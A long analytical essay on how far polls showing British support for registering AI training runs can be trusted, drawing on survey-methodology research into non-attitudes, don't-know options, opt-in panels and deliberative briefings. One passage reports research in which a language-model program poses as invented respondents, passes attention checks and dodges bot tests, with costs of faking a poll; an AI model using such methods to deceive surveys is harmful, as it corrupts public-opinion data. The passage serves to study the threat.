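The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people answer survey questions about issues on which they have no real opinion, and he called their answers non-attitudes. His evidence came from a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981) reviews this evidence and the objections to it. The national split on each issue barely moved, yet many individuals switched sides. Correlations between a person's answers two years apart were only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The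 correlations were typically just as high over four years. If people had been changing their minds, four years should have produced more changes than two.

Converse proposed that the public consisted of people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random. If 20 out of 100 respondents switch sides between two interviews, his model implies that all 20 were guessing, because people with fixed opinions never switch. A guesser has an even chance of repeating the earlier answer, so about 20 more guessers should have given the same answer twice. That makes about 40 guessers and 60 people with fixed opinions.

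The model also predicts answers in the third interview. Of the 20 people who switched, about half should switch again. Of the 80 who looked consistent, the 60 with opinions and about half of the 20 hidden guessers should repeat their answers, for a total of about 70. Converse's predictions matched the real correlations almost perfectly on a question about power and housing, and were fairly close on the other questions.

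Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews Converse had used and concluded in 1975 that the error lay mainly in the survey questions instead, because a vague question can draw different answers from a person whose opinion has not changed. Smith thinks Converse's two groups are too neat, since people range from those with firm convictions to those with no idea what the question means. He also points out that Converse never made clear whether a non-attitude includes a sincere judgement that someone forms on first hearing of an issue.

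This ambiguity matters a great deal for registration, because very few British adults can have had a view on registering training runs before YouGov asked. The strictest definition would therefore count the answers of nearly all of the 74% as non-attitudes. That seems too harsh, since a person who hears the proposal, roughly understands it and likes it has given a useful answer. The troubling answers are those from people who did not understand the proposal.

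Smith's review cites a 1956 study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. But Smith also lists a low share of don't-knows among the signs that a question will get consistent answers, which favours ControlAI. Other signs on the list are closeness to everyday life and importance to the public, both of which training runs lacked in 2023.

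### Opinions about laws that do not exist

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati found a more direct way to catch people answering without knowledge. They invented a law, the 1975 Public Affairs Act, told respondents that some people wanted to repeal it, and asked whether they agreed. HuffPost reports that 20% to 40% of Americans gave an opinion in a series of surveys on invented or little-known laws. When the researchers added the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" in one experiment, the share with an opinion on the Public Affairs Act fell from 24% to 4%.

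YouGov later repeated the test online in both countries. HuffPost, its American partner, found that 15% gave an opinion and 85% chose "unsure". In Britain 9% wanted to repeal the act and 9% wanted to keep it, according to Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

The British result is the best evidence for ControlAI's argument. YouGov also ran the ControlAI polls, and 82% of its British respondents gave no opinion on the Public Affairs Act, compared with 18% on registration. Most people were not treating "large training runs" as a meaningless phrase, however they understood it.

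But the name "Public Affairs Act" gives almost no clue to what the law might do. In Germany, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) found in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* that invented names that do give a clue get far more opinions. They asked 1,288 members of an online panel whether their opinion of various organisations, six of them invented, was mostly positive or mostly negative. A random half saw a "don't know" option, while the others could only skip the question.

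| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion, "don't know" offered | Gave an opinion, "don't know" not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 63% | 86% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 41% | 78% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 24% | 66% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 22% | 65% |
| World Space Agency | 21% | 59% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 7% | 40% |

Even with "don't know" on the screen, nearly two thirds of respondents rated a court that had never existed, and about three quarters of them rated it positively. Only 7% rated a foundation whose name gave no clue about what it was. An online panel that readily answers "don't know" about one thing can therefore still readily rate another that it cannot know about.

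The registration question is much more like the question about the Environmental Court than the one about the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation. Someone who has never heard of a training run can still tell that the government would be monitoring AI companies. That is enough for them to answer, and they might well give the same answer if the question had named some other technical activity.

### Guesswork or interpretation?

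Researchers disagree about how people arrive at their answers to such questions. Converse thought they answered at random, as if flipping a mental coin. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two American survey researchers, proposed instead that people work out what an unfamiliar law probably does and judge that. When they asked about the Agricultural Trade Act, a real law that almost nobody had heard of, nearly two thirds of those with an opinion were in favour, whereas random answers would have split about evenly.

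Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found some support for this in Britain. Interviewers asked each person face to face about one of two invented bills, and 11% took a side on an Agricultural Trade Bill and 15% on a Monetary Control Bill. Labour supporters were more likely than others to favour the trade bill. Sturgis and Smith suspect these supporters connected the bill with aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were in the news at the time.

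If people interpret the question sensibly, a "yes" to registration is a real opinion about something broader, such as whether the state should know what AI companies are building. This would be good news for ControlAI.

Andersen and colleagues are less optimistic. They timed the answers and found that quicker ones were more likely to be opinions about things that did not exist. The average answer took about three seconds, which leaves little time to work out what an unknown organisation does. They conclude that people pick up a clue from the name and react to it almost automatically. The timing evidence is not conclusive, because very few people answered slowly, and habitually slow respondents seemed to become more likely again to give such opinions. Still, it is fairly likely that many answers in an online poll are three-second reactions to the words "AI companies" and "register".

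People also take cues from party names. When HuffPost told respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed with repeal. The effect was weaker but still clear in Britain. YouGov's *The degree of tribal partisanship in the UK is high* reports that 24% of Labour voters objected when told that Conservatives wanted repeal, about twice the share who objected when no party was mentioned. The registration question, as ControlAI summarizes it, doesn't mention a party. If a party backed registration, the don't-know share would probably fall even if nobody learned more about training runs.

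### Does a don't-know option help?

Polls always get fewer opinions when they offer "don't know" as an answer. Schuman and Presser typically found that offering it raised the share of the sample who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. They used the term "floaters" for people who say "don't know" when it is offered but give an opinion when it isn't, and admitted that they did not understand this group well.

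Krosnick, Holbrook, Berent and colleagues (2002) argued in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* that offering a "don't know" option mostly encourages people to avoid thinking. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to get past the question. The more optimistic view is that floaters, who choose "don't know" only when it is offered, have no opinion, so offering it removes noise from the results. In nine experiments across three household surveys, Krosnick and colleagues found that the least educated respondents were the most attracted to the option, and that leaving it out did not make the remaining answers worse. Many pollsters stopped offering it as a result.

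Those interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone, where an interviewer could record "I don't know" even if the question didn't offer it. Online surveys have no interviewer, so Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) repeated the test online in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered a randomly chosen half of them a "don't know" option. All respondents could skip questions.

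Without a "don't know" option, respondents skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. With the option, they gave no opinion 2,868 times (15%), and average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8%, enough to turn some majorities into minorities. On most of the policies, between 6% and 13% of respondents chose "don't know", but on the estate tax 38.5% did.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Offering a "don't know" option moved the balance between support and opposition among people who gave an opinion by only about one point on average, which could be chance. Krosnick and colleagues would expect that if the option mainly gave people with ordinary opinions an excuse not to state them. But on the estate tax, the least informed respondents split almost evenly over keeping it when they had no "don't know" option. When they had one, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted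 to keep the tax. Guessing seems to have pulled the first result towards 50–50. The option seems to matter little for familiar issues, but quite a lot for obscure ones among people who know least.

Registration is an obscure issue, so YouGov was right to offer "don't know", and ControlAI deserves credit for publishing the result. But in its argument, ControlAI overlooks that the option reduces made-up answers without eliminating them, as the Environmental Court example shows.

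### Unsure about what?

Some AI polls don't let respondents say they are unsure. A month before the ControlAI poll, the survey firm SSRS asked 1,006 Americans whether a federal agency should regulate the use of AI. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reports 62% in support and 38% opposed. The only published answer options are "support" and "oppose".

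Some of the gap between the 38% opposed in Vanderbilt's poll and the 8% who opposed registration in Britain may come from unsure respondents who had no don't-know option. If 18% of the American sample had no opinion and split evenly, removing them would leave 53% in favour and 29% against, so the missing option would explain about nine points of the 30-point gap. If 39% had no opinion, as in AIPI's question about the NIST foundation, the same calculation gives roughly 43% to 19%, almost exactly AIPI's result of 43% to 18%. The two questions are about different things, and nobody knows how many of Vanderbilt's respondents were unsure, but the underlying distribution of opinion could be much the same in both polls.

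Within the January 2025 AIPI poll, the unsure share depended on the kind of question, even though the same 1,228 people answered all of them:

| Question in the AIPI poll, January 2025 | Not sure |
|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 20% |
| Compulsory cybersecurity standards for AI developers | 23% |
| Authorising the US AI Safety Institute in law | 32% |
| A ban on larger systems or no regulation | 34% |
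| A bill combining authorisation with test facilities, prizes and datasets | 38% |
| A foundation to support NIST | 39% |

AIPI got its highest share of unsure answers on the foundation question, even though it explained what NIST does and what the foundation would be for. The cybersecurity question had no such background but mentioned theft by foreign adversaries. People seem to find it easier to take a side when a question mentions a danger than when it describes an administrative arrangement.

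Only 18% answered "don't know" to YouGov's question about a register, which is surprisingly low for a question about an administrative arrangement. On the closest American question, AIPI's 2024 item on cloud companies tracking who builds AI models, 31% of Californians were unsure, and 36% of respondents were unsure when Searchlight offered a choice between a research ban and no regulation. "Not sure" may be easier to choose than "don't know", because a person can lean one way and still be unsure, and panels differ in how readily their members choose such answers. Even so, the gap is a reason to suspect that YouGov's questionnaire contained a hint, perhaps in earlier questions, that made the register question easier to answer.

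### Who says "don't know"

People who know less about politics choose "don't know" more often. Elkjær and Wlezien asked respondents five factual questions. Offering "don't know" raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who got none or one right, and by about 10 points among those who got four or five right. Jones notes that men were twice as likely as women to give an opinion in the British test of the Public Affairs Act, a difference that cannot reflect greater knowledge of the act because it was fictitious.

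Giving an opinion is a poor sign of being informed. Sturgis and Smith found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to take a side on an invented bill, while people who did well on a short political quiz were somewhat less likely to. For an invented trade bill, the effect of interest was stronger when interviewers asked about interest before asking about the bill. Someone who has just claimed to follow politics may feel awkward admitting ignorance.

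Reporting only the level of support can also distort comparisons between groups. AIPI found that 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans supported authorising the AI Safety Institute, a gap of 15 points. But 38% of Republicans were not sure, compared with 26% of Democrats. Among those who took a side, 85% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans were in favour, a gap of 8 points. Much of the original gap therefore reflected greater uncertainty among Republicans rather than opposition.

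ControlAI published no breakdown of who answered "don't know" on registration. If the don't-knows followed the usual pattern, men and politically confident people were overrepresented among the 82% who took a side. This is another reason to prefer the 74% figure, which counts all respondents, to the 90% that results from excluding the don't-knows.

### How many of the 74% could have been guessing?

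The low opposition to registration puts a limit on one kind of guesswork. Anyone who guessed "disagree" must be among the 8% who disagreed. If guessers split evenly, then at most another 8% guessed "agree", and at least 66% of the sample agreed for some better reason. More generally:

least informed support = 74 − 8 × (number who guess "agree" for each one who guesses "disagree")

"Informed" here means only that the person had some grasp of the proposal. The result depends on how lopsided the guesses were:

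| How guessers split | "Agree" for each "disagree" | Most of the sample that could be guessing | Least informed support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, as Converse supposed | 1 | 16% | 66% |
| Roughly as on the Agricultural Trade Act | 2 | 24% | 58% |
| As on the Environmental Court, with "don't know" offered | 3.2 | 34% | 48% |
| Exactly as the whole British sample did on registration | 9.25 | 82% | 0% |

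These are worst cases, because they assume that nobody had a real objection to registration. If half of the 8% had one, the figure in the Environmental Court row would rise from 48% to 61%. Random guessing alone therefore cannot explain the majority. Guesses that lean heavily towards "agree" could, and a question about making AI companies answer to the government is the kind that might produce them.

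ControlAI therefore reads too much into the 18% don't-know figure. It shows that most people took a side when they could easily have declined, and that too few were undecided to affect the result. It is weak evidence that people understood what they were agreeing to. Asking people how sure they felt would not help much either. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, 79% of those who gave an opinion on the estate tax said they were fairly or extremely sure of it.

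A pollster could test ControlAI's argument using Bishop's method. The pollster would ask half the sample about registering large training runs and ask the other half the same question about "large calibration cycles", a term that sounds technical but has no meaning in AI policy. Both halves could answer "don't know", and the pollster would explain the trick at the end, as Andersen and colleagues did. If most people said "don't know" about calibration cycles, ControlAI's inference would look much stronger. If 70% agreed that companies should register those too, the 74% would measure how people feel about AI companies.

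## Who is surveyed and who pays for the survey

In October 2023, YouGov surveyed 2,086 people to estimate the views of more than 50 million UK adults. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how YouGov recruited the respondents and whether they answered honestly. Like most of the polls above, this one used an opt-in panel, whose members sign up to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. ControlAI paid for the survey and had a stake in the results.

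### Volunteers and random samples

YouGov has its own panel of volunteers. AIPI reaches other companies' panels through Cint Exchange, an online marketplace for survey respondents. In June 2026, Cint supplied AIPI with 1,007 likely voters within two days. People who never join a panel have no chance of being in such a sample, and nobody can calculate the chance for anyone else.

A random sample starts from a list that covers nearly everyone. The British research firm Verian takes addresses from the Royal Mail's database, and only people living at those addresses can join its Public Voice panel. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes this as relatively expensive. NatCen, a social research institute, invites people to join its panel who were already selected at random for its own or others' studies, such as the British Social Attitudes survey, according to its *How does the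 public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. It also telephones members who are not online.

People can still decline to answer. Verian invited 5,803 panel members to a poll on AI tools in December 2025, and about a quarter took part. NatCen got answers from 62% of the 5,650 members it invited to a survey on AI in late 2024, but it gave them a month to respond, while Verian's poll lasted three days. Both rates leave out everyone who had refused to join the panel.

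### What weighting can repair

Weighting can partly correct an unrepresentative sample. In Verian's sample, 27% of respondents had not voted in the 2024 general election, compared with 46% of adults. Correcting for that alone makes each non-voter count as about 1.7 people (46 ÷ 27) and each voter as about 0.74 (54 ÷ 73). This matters for AI polls because non-voters in ControlAI's 2023 poll seem to have been less supportive of some of the proposals.

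Weighting works if the non-voters who answered think like those who didn't, but it cannot supply the views of people missing from the sample. An online panel can have the right number of over-65s after weighting, but they will all be people who use the internet and are willing to take surveys. Verian also interviewed only online, and 23% of its respondents over 65 had never heard of ChatGPT or any similar tool.

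AIPI's June 2026 poll illustrates how much precision weighting can cost. With 1,007 people and opinion evenly split, a simple random sample would have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,007) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points. Turning the formula round gives the number of people in a simple random sample with that margin:

1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.042² ≈ 545

AIPI's poll weights responses by gender, race, education, age and past vote, and gives less weight to people who failed attention checks. After this weighting, it is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 545 people. That is enough to establish a result like 78% to 8%, but not a difference of three or four points.

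The 4.2-point margin of error covers only chance error, and only if the volunteers behave like a random sample. AIPI's evidence that they do is a 2023 test in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word and got similar results. This suggests that AIPI's results don't depend on its particular suppliers of respondents. But YouGov's respondents are volunteers too, so the test could not reveal an error that both samples share.

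### People who will answer anything

Some volunteers click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward. Mercer (2026) measured this problem for the Pew Research Center in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. The 11,114 American respondents came from Cint's Lucid Marketplace, which has the same owner as AIPI's supplier. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of four such trap questions.

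Many of these people tend to answer yes whatever the question. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, while Pew found 1% to 2% on a similar measure in random samples in 2023. Moving an answer from the bottom of the list to the top also raised its share by an average of 7 points. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of yes-sayers to 1% and the order effect to 3 points. Ordinary attention checks work less well, and Mercer notes that many of them miss most bogus respondents and confuse honest ones.

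A 2024 YouGov survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, found that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. YouGov later found enough fraudulent respondents to make "a few points difference" and admitted that it had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. YouGov also cited the survey's unusual design, which had special quotas for young people by ethnicity. Fraud has more effect in groups that are hard to reach, so an ordinary national sample should be less affected.

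An error of a few percentage points can greatly distort a small figure. In December 2023, a YouGov/Economist poll suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly wrong. Pew put the real figure closer to 3%, according to UnHerd.

The same few points do much less to a figure of 74%. Suppose the worst case for ControlAI, in which every false respondent agreed that companies should register large training runs. Taking them out leaves:

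genuine support = (74 − false respondents) ÷ (100 − false respondents)

with everything on the right as a percentage of the original sample. Opposition works the same way, starting from 8.

| False respondents, all agreeing | Genuine support | Genuine opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, the yes-sayers in Pew's sample | 72% | 9% |
| 18%, those who failed Pew's trap questions | 68% | 10% |
| 48% | 50% | 15% |
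| 66% | 24% | 24% |

Nearly half the respondents would have to be bogus before majority support disappeared, and two thirds before opinion was evenly split. An order effect as large as the one Pew found wouldn't eliminate the majority either. If YouGov always listed "agree" first, averaging over both orders would lower the 74% by about 3.5 points.

But errors like these could easily reverse the order of proposals that are three points apart, such as registration and the regulation of model creation. They also make results for young people unreliable, because false respondents often claim to be young. Any guessing by honest respondents who didn't understand the question adds further error.

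### Programs that take surveys

Some survey respondents may not be people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes online surveys by itself, using OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. The program takes on an invented person's age, education, income and party, keeps its answers consistent with each other, and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also nearly always declined requests meant to expose machines, such as reciting the Constitution.

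Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed the apparent leader in national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. Those polls averaged 1,599 respondents each and were nearly tied, while the lead for registration in Britain was 66 points. Creating that lead from an evenly divided public would have taken about 1,377 fake supporters among YouGov's 2,086 respondents. This is far-fetched for October 2023, a year and a half before OpenAI released o4-mini.

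Polls from 2026 are more exposed to AI agents answering as respondents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a survey with AI-detection tests on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on an older crowdwork service, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. It was 8.6% at Verasight and 11.8% in a sample from Cint, though the Cint figure is very rough because it represents only nine of 76 respondents. Humans who paste in answers can also fail the tests.

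In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's program only completed surveys it was given. It did not have to join a managed panel, build a credible history there or get past the checks that panels run across many surveys. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound.

The one program that Zhang and colleagues could not catch, whose designer knew all their tests, cost $6.23 per survey to run and would have earned only $1. A lobby that wanted to fake a poll would not need to make a profit, and 1,377 completed surveys at that price would cost it less than $9,000. The difficult part would be getting so many accounts onto a panel and into the same poll.

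AI-generated answers to survey questions about AI rules might make the public look more relaxed than it is. In the same study, ratings of how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys were higher among responses that failed the tests than among other responses.

### A random sample on AI

NatCen surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 for the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. This survey is the best check on the opt-in polls. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators, not just companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Few people answered "don't know".

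The 88% in NatCen's sample, which nobody could volunteer for, is well above the 70% who told YouGov a year earlier that the government should be able to prohibit a model's release. If volunteers on opt-in panels were the main source of the apparent demand for AI rules, NatCen should have found less of it. The size of the gap means little, because it is easier to call a power important than to support using it, and NatCen's question mentioned serious harm and followed questions about eight uses of AI and the worries they raise.

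The 88% figure also concerns products in use. A regulator with this power could withdraw a chatbot or a faulty system for assessing benefit claims, but the power would give it no information about a model still in training. Another power on the list, access to developers' safety information, is closer to registration because it could cover unfinished models. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that more than 75% of respondents said it was "very important" for the authorities to have these kinds of powers.

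NatCen's panel had only 353 Black members, 198 of whom took part in the survey, and the institute thinks the survey still reached too few people with poor digital skills. These gaps are much too small to explain the 88% figure.

### What a sponsor can choose

ControlAI and AIPI, which both pay for polls, campaign for caution on AI. Opponents of regulation also pay for polls, as they did over California's SB 1047. ControlAI hired an outside pollster, while AIPI writes and runs its own questionnaires.

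The sponsor of a poll chooses its topic, even when a reputable pollster does its best to interview real people and counts their answers correctly. The results can therefore give a one-sided impression even if respondents answer sincerely. For example, ControlAI's published results from 2023 cover a dozen ways of controlling AI or its makers, but include no question about what people would give up in return, such as cheaper services or earlier medical advances.

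Sponsors also influence the wording, since they usually know what they want to ask. In an interview with Full Fact (2010), the British pollster Anthony Wells said that few clients want to skew the answers and that most are just not practised at writing fair questions. An honest campaigner can slant a question without noticing, because the campaign's description of the problem sounds neutral to the people running it. Pollsters can refuse the job, and Wells argued that they would not risk their reputation for pressure groups, which bring in little money compared with big companies. Wells was describing his own profession, though, and the SB 1047 polls show that professional firms will field very lopsided questions.

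Finally, the sponsor decides what to publish. AIPI published all eight of its June 2026 results on federal oversight. If it had released only the highest, 78%, the figure would have been accurate but misleading. In PoliticsHome's *The cost of concealment* (2026), Alastair McCapra, head of Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations, defends selective emphasis as "the ordinary craft of communications" and objects only to hiding who paid. But omitting unfavourable results can mislead readers about public opinion as much as hiding the sponsor's name can.

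### What readers can check

The British Polling Council, an association of polling companies, requires reports of a member's poll to name the client and give the dates, method, sample size and population covered, according to its *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*. Within two working days, the pollster must post the full tables or supply them on request. The tables show the exact questions in the order people answered them, every answer option, and the numbers before and after weighting.

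The rules also apply when a client publishes results from a private poll. The client may keep other findings confidential, but not if they bear on the published topics or if the order of the questions matters. The pollster has to release any unpublished findings that cast doubt on the published ones.

The British Polling Council's rule is not always followed. In September 2026 the Council said that the rule had clearly been breached when The Times and The Telegraph carried three polls by the firm JL Partners without mentioning that they were for the political party Reform UK. The Council does not rule on complaints about question wording or sampling, and its *Making A Complaint* explains that members may not present their membership as a quality mark. Its rules do not cover American polls such as AIPI's, though AIPI publishes its full questions.

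Under the Council's rules, anyone can ask YouGov, which is a member, for the tables from the October 2023 poll instead of relying on ControlAI's paraphrases.

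## What people know about AI training, and what they choose after a briefing

Even a perfect sample of British adults would consist mostly of people who have never had a reason to learn what a training run is. How much weight their support for registration deserves depends partly on what they understand and partly on whether learning more would change their minds. The evidence on what they understand is patchy. The best evidence on whether information changes minds comes from University of Maryland researchers, who give people a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking them to decide.

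### What surveys have tested

No published survey seems to have tested whether people know what a training run is, what compute measures, or which models a compute threshold would cover. The closest questions are about how AI systems work in general.

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes an American survey in which 28% of respondents knew that a chatbot answers by guessing the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script. On a related question, older people tended to believe that programmers had written the rules.

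These mistakes matter when people are asked about training. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a database would take training to mean filling it with information. The obvious worry is then whose information it is, so they might want a register to protect medical records or novelists. Someone who thinks a chatbot follows a script would see nothing to train. The main reason for wanting notice of a large run is that it may produce a model with dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, and neither belief leads to that concern.

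More people grasp that AI learns from data. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports on a true-or-false test of 1,547 Americans, created by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in which substantial majorities knew this. Only 16% passed, though, which took 12 right answers out of 20. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would pass more often than that:

[C(20,12) + C(20,13) + … + C(20,20)] ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.25

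Here C(20,12) is the number of ways to get exactly 12 of the 20 right, and so on. A quarter of people answering by coin toss would pass, so pure guessing can't explain the low pass rate. Many participants must have held definite but wrong beliefs or, if the test allowed it, declined to answer.

In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans could identify "LLM" as "large language model", the type of system behind chatbots, and 48% were not sure. Even among people who used AI every day, only 41% got it right. Yet in a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, majorities claimed a basic understanding or a working knowledge of AI. The institute judged the public's knowledge "broad, but not deep". Most respondents had a moderate grasp of what current AI can do, such as translating or recommending films, but that has little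 to do with how companies build it.

### What people have in mind when they read "AI"

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave 2,000 Americans a list of ten technologies, including Google Search and driverless cars, and asked which of them use AI. For randomly chosen respondents, they replaced "AI" with "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". The choice of term affected the answers for every technology except social robots, according to the results from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

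Haste probably explains some of the apparent ignorance in that experiment. The median respondent took 13 minutes to complete the survey. Among those who finished faster, each minute less was associated with selecting about 0.28 fewer technologies, so someone who finished in five minutes would be expected to select about two fewer than someone who took 13.

In another experiment in the same survey, respondents said whether they agreed that the technology should be carefully managed, with the technology randomly described as "AI", "robots" or both. Overall, 82% of Americans agreed and 12% did not know. The choice of term made no detectable difference, although people did distinguish between the terms when asked what they covered.

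Chatbots have since become the standard example of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

The image that comes to mind may affect people's verdict on AI. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, repeated a question from the pollster Ipsos about whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. It put the question to 500 American adults in October 2025, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about. Half agreed that the benefits were greater and 20% disagreed. Their reasons split them sharply:

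| What respondents had considered | Share of sample | Benefits greater | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals, such as saving time | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society, such as lost jobs | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven overstates its findings when it concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered, so people may have chosen reasons to fit their answers. And someone who already dislikes AI is more likely to think of job losses. The replication also did not reproduce Ipsos's original result, an almost even split of 42% to 41%.

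Even so, the split is big enough to matter for registration. A question about what AI companies must tell an authority leads people to think about society, and they are probably more worried when they answer it than when they are asked whether AI is useful.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports spoken answers to open-ended questions from 1,087 American adults, collected in March and April 2026. When asked how they felt about AI, a third gave answers that Slingshot classed as concerned but mixed. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control.

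People raised regulation without prompting, which suggests that they want oversight even before a pollster asks about it. But Slingshot's summary doesn't mention training or computing power among their concerns. Most respondents also had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart.

Opinions about specific uses could also differ from opinions about the general idea. Respondents mostly opposed AI in war, but when Slingshot Strategies told them that the US military had used it to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, more supported this use than opposed it. The two questions aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one began by mentioning Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Still, the result suggests that a general wish for caution may not translate into support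 for each particular rule.

### How the Maryland surveys worked

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to give people the information they lack. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the record of its 2024 study, says the method "puts citizens in the shoes of elected officials". The full questionnaire is in the program's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence*, which 3,610 registered voters completed in February 2024.

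Respondents first read that older programs followed fixed instructions, while newer ones learn from examples and can come up with their own solutions. They then read about benefits, such as new drugs and several trillion dollars of economic growth, and about dangers, from biased decisions to programs that humans can no longer control. The background text added that other experts consider the long-term fears exaggerated.

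The researchers next presented a choice between two approaches. A government can act after a product has harmed someone, or it can try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs. The researchers then described a specific proposal and presented arguments for and against it in turn. Respondents rated each from "very convincing" to "very unconvincing". Finally, they saw the proposal again, scored it from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

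The first proposal, "pre-testing", would require new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests before general use. The second would let the government audit such programs already in use, and make companies fix any problems. The third would make companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained a program, including a summary of the data and how they obtained it. A random two thirds of the sample, about 2,400 people, considered this proposal.

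A different but overlapping two thirds considered an international treaty on "large-scale" AI. Countries that signed would agree on rules for developing and using such systems, such as the rule that humans must always be able to shut them down. An international agency would monitor and inspect large projects, and the countries would have to disclose information about them.

The Program for Public Consultation repeated much of the survey with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 (*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*). It expected this version to take about 20 minutes, and did not ask about the treaty on large-scale AI.

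### How convincing people found each side

Large majorities found each argument for regulation convincing, and majorities also found most of the arguments against it convincing. Respondents read no arguments specifically about audits, but they had just read ten about pre-testing.

| Proposal | Argument, in brief | Convincing, 2024 | Convincing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing | For: prevent mass harm, as with drugs and chemicals | 86% | 83% |
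| | Against: caution would hurt innovation and raise prices | 51% | 60% |
| | For: companies cut corners to beat their rivals | 84% | 84% |
| | Against: industry can develop tests faster by itself | 59% | 64% |
| | For: an AI program wrongly accused thousands of fraud | 87% | 84% |
| | Against: companies are already liable under existing law | 56% | 62% |
| | For: insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 87% | 82% |
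| | Against: companies that harm customers will lose them | 49% | 59% |
| | For: many programs treat some groups worse than others | 81% | 77% |
| | Against: officials could build their own bias into the tests | 66% | 69% |
| Disclosure of training | For: tests of a program's outputs can't find every problem | 79% | 78% |
| | Against: the government might leak companies' secrets | 60% | 59% |
| | For: illegal data collection would otherwise stay hidden | 83% | 80% |
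| | Against: officials should have to go to a judge first | 68% | 66% |
| Treaty on large-scale AI | For: an AI problem in one country can spread to all | 85% | – |
| | Against: foreign inspectors would violate national sovereignty | 58% | – |

In 2024, 83% of the sample accepted the argument about illegal data collection and 68% accepted the opposing one about going to a judge, so at least 51% found both convincing (83 + 68 − 100). These people may have been truly ambivalent, since both arguments have some merit, or they may tend to call any well-written paragraph convincing.

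The arguments also seem to have had a limited effect on the final decision, which most people appear to have based on something other than the balance of arguments. Between the two surveys, the opponents' five arguments about pre-testing became six points more convincing on average and the supporters' five became three points less convincing, but support for pre-testing fell by only two points. The comparison isn't exact because the 2025 sample included adults who were not registered to vote.

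### What people chose

The program and its partner, Voice of the People, asked about several of the same proposals again in a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, according to Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). The questions were short, and the version for states and congressional districts, in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), contains no briefing or arguments.

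| Proposal | After a briefing, 2024 | After a briefing, 2025 | In the short survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing | 81% | 79% | 78% |
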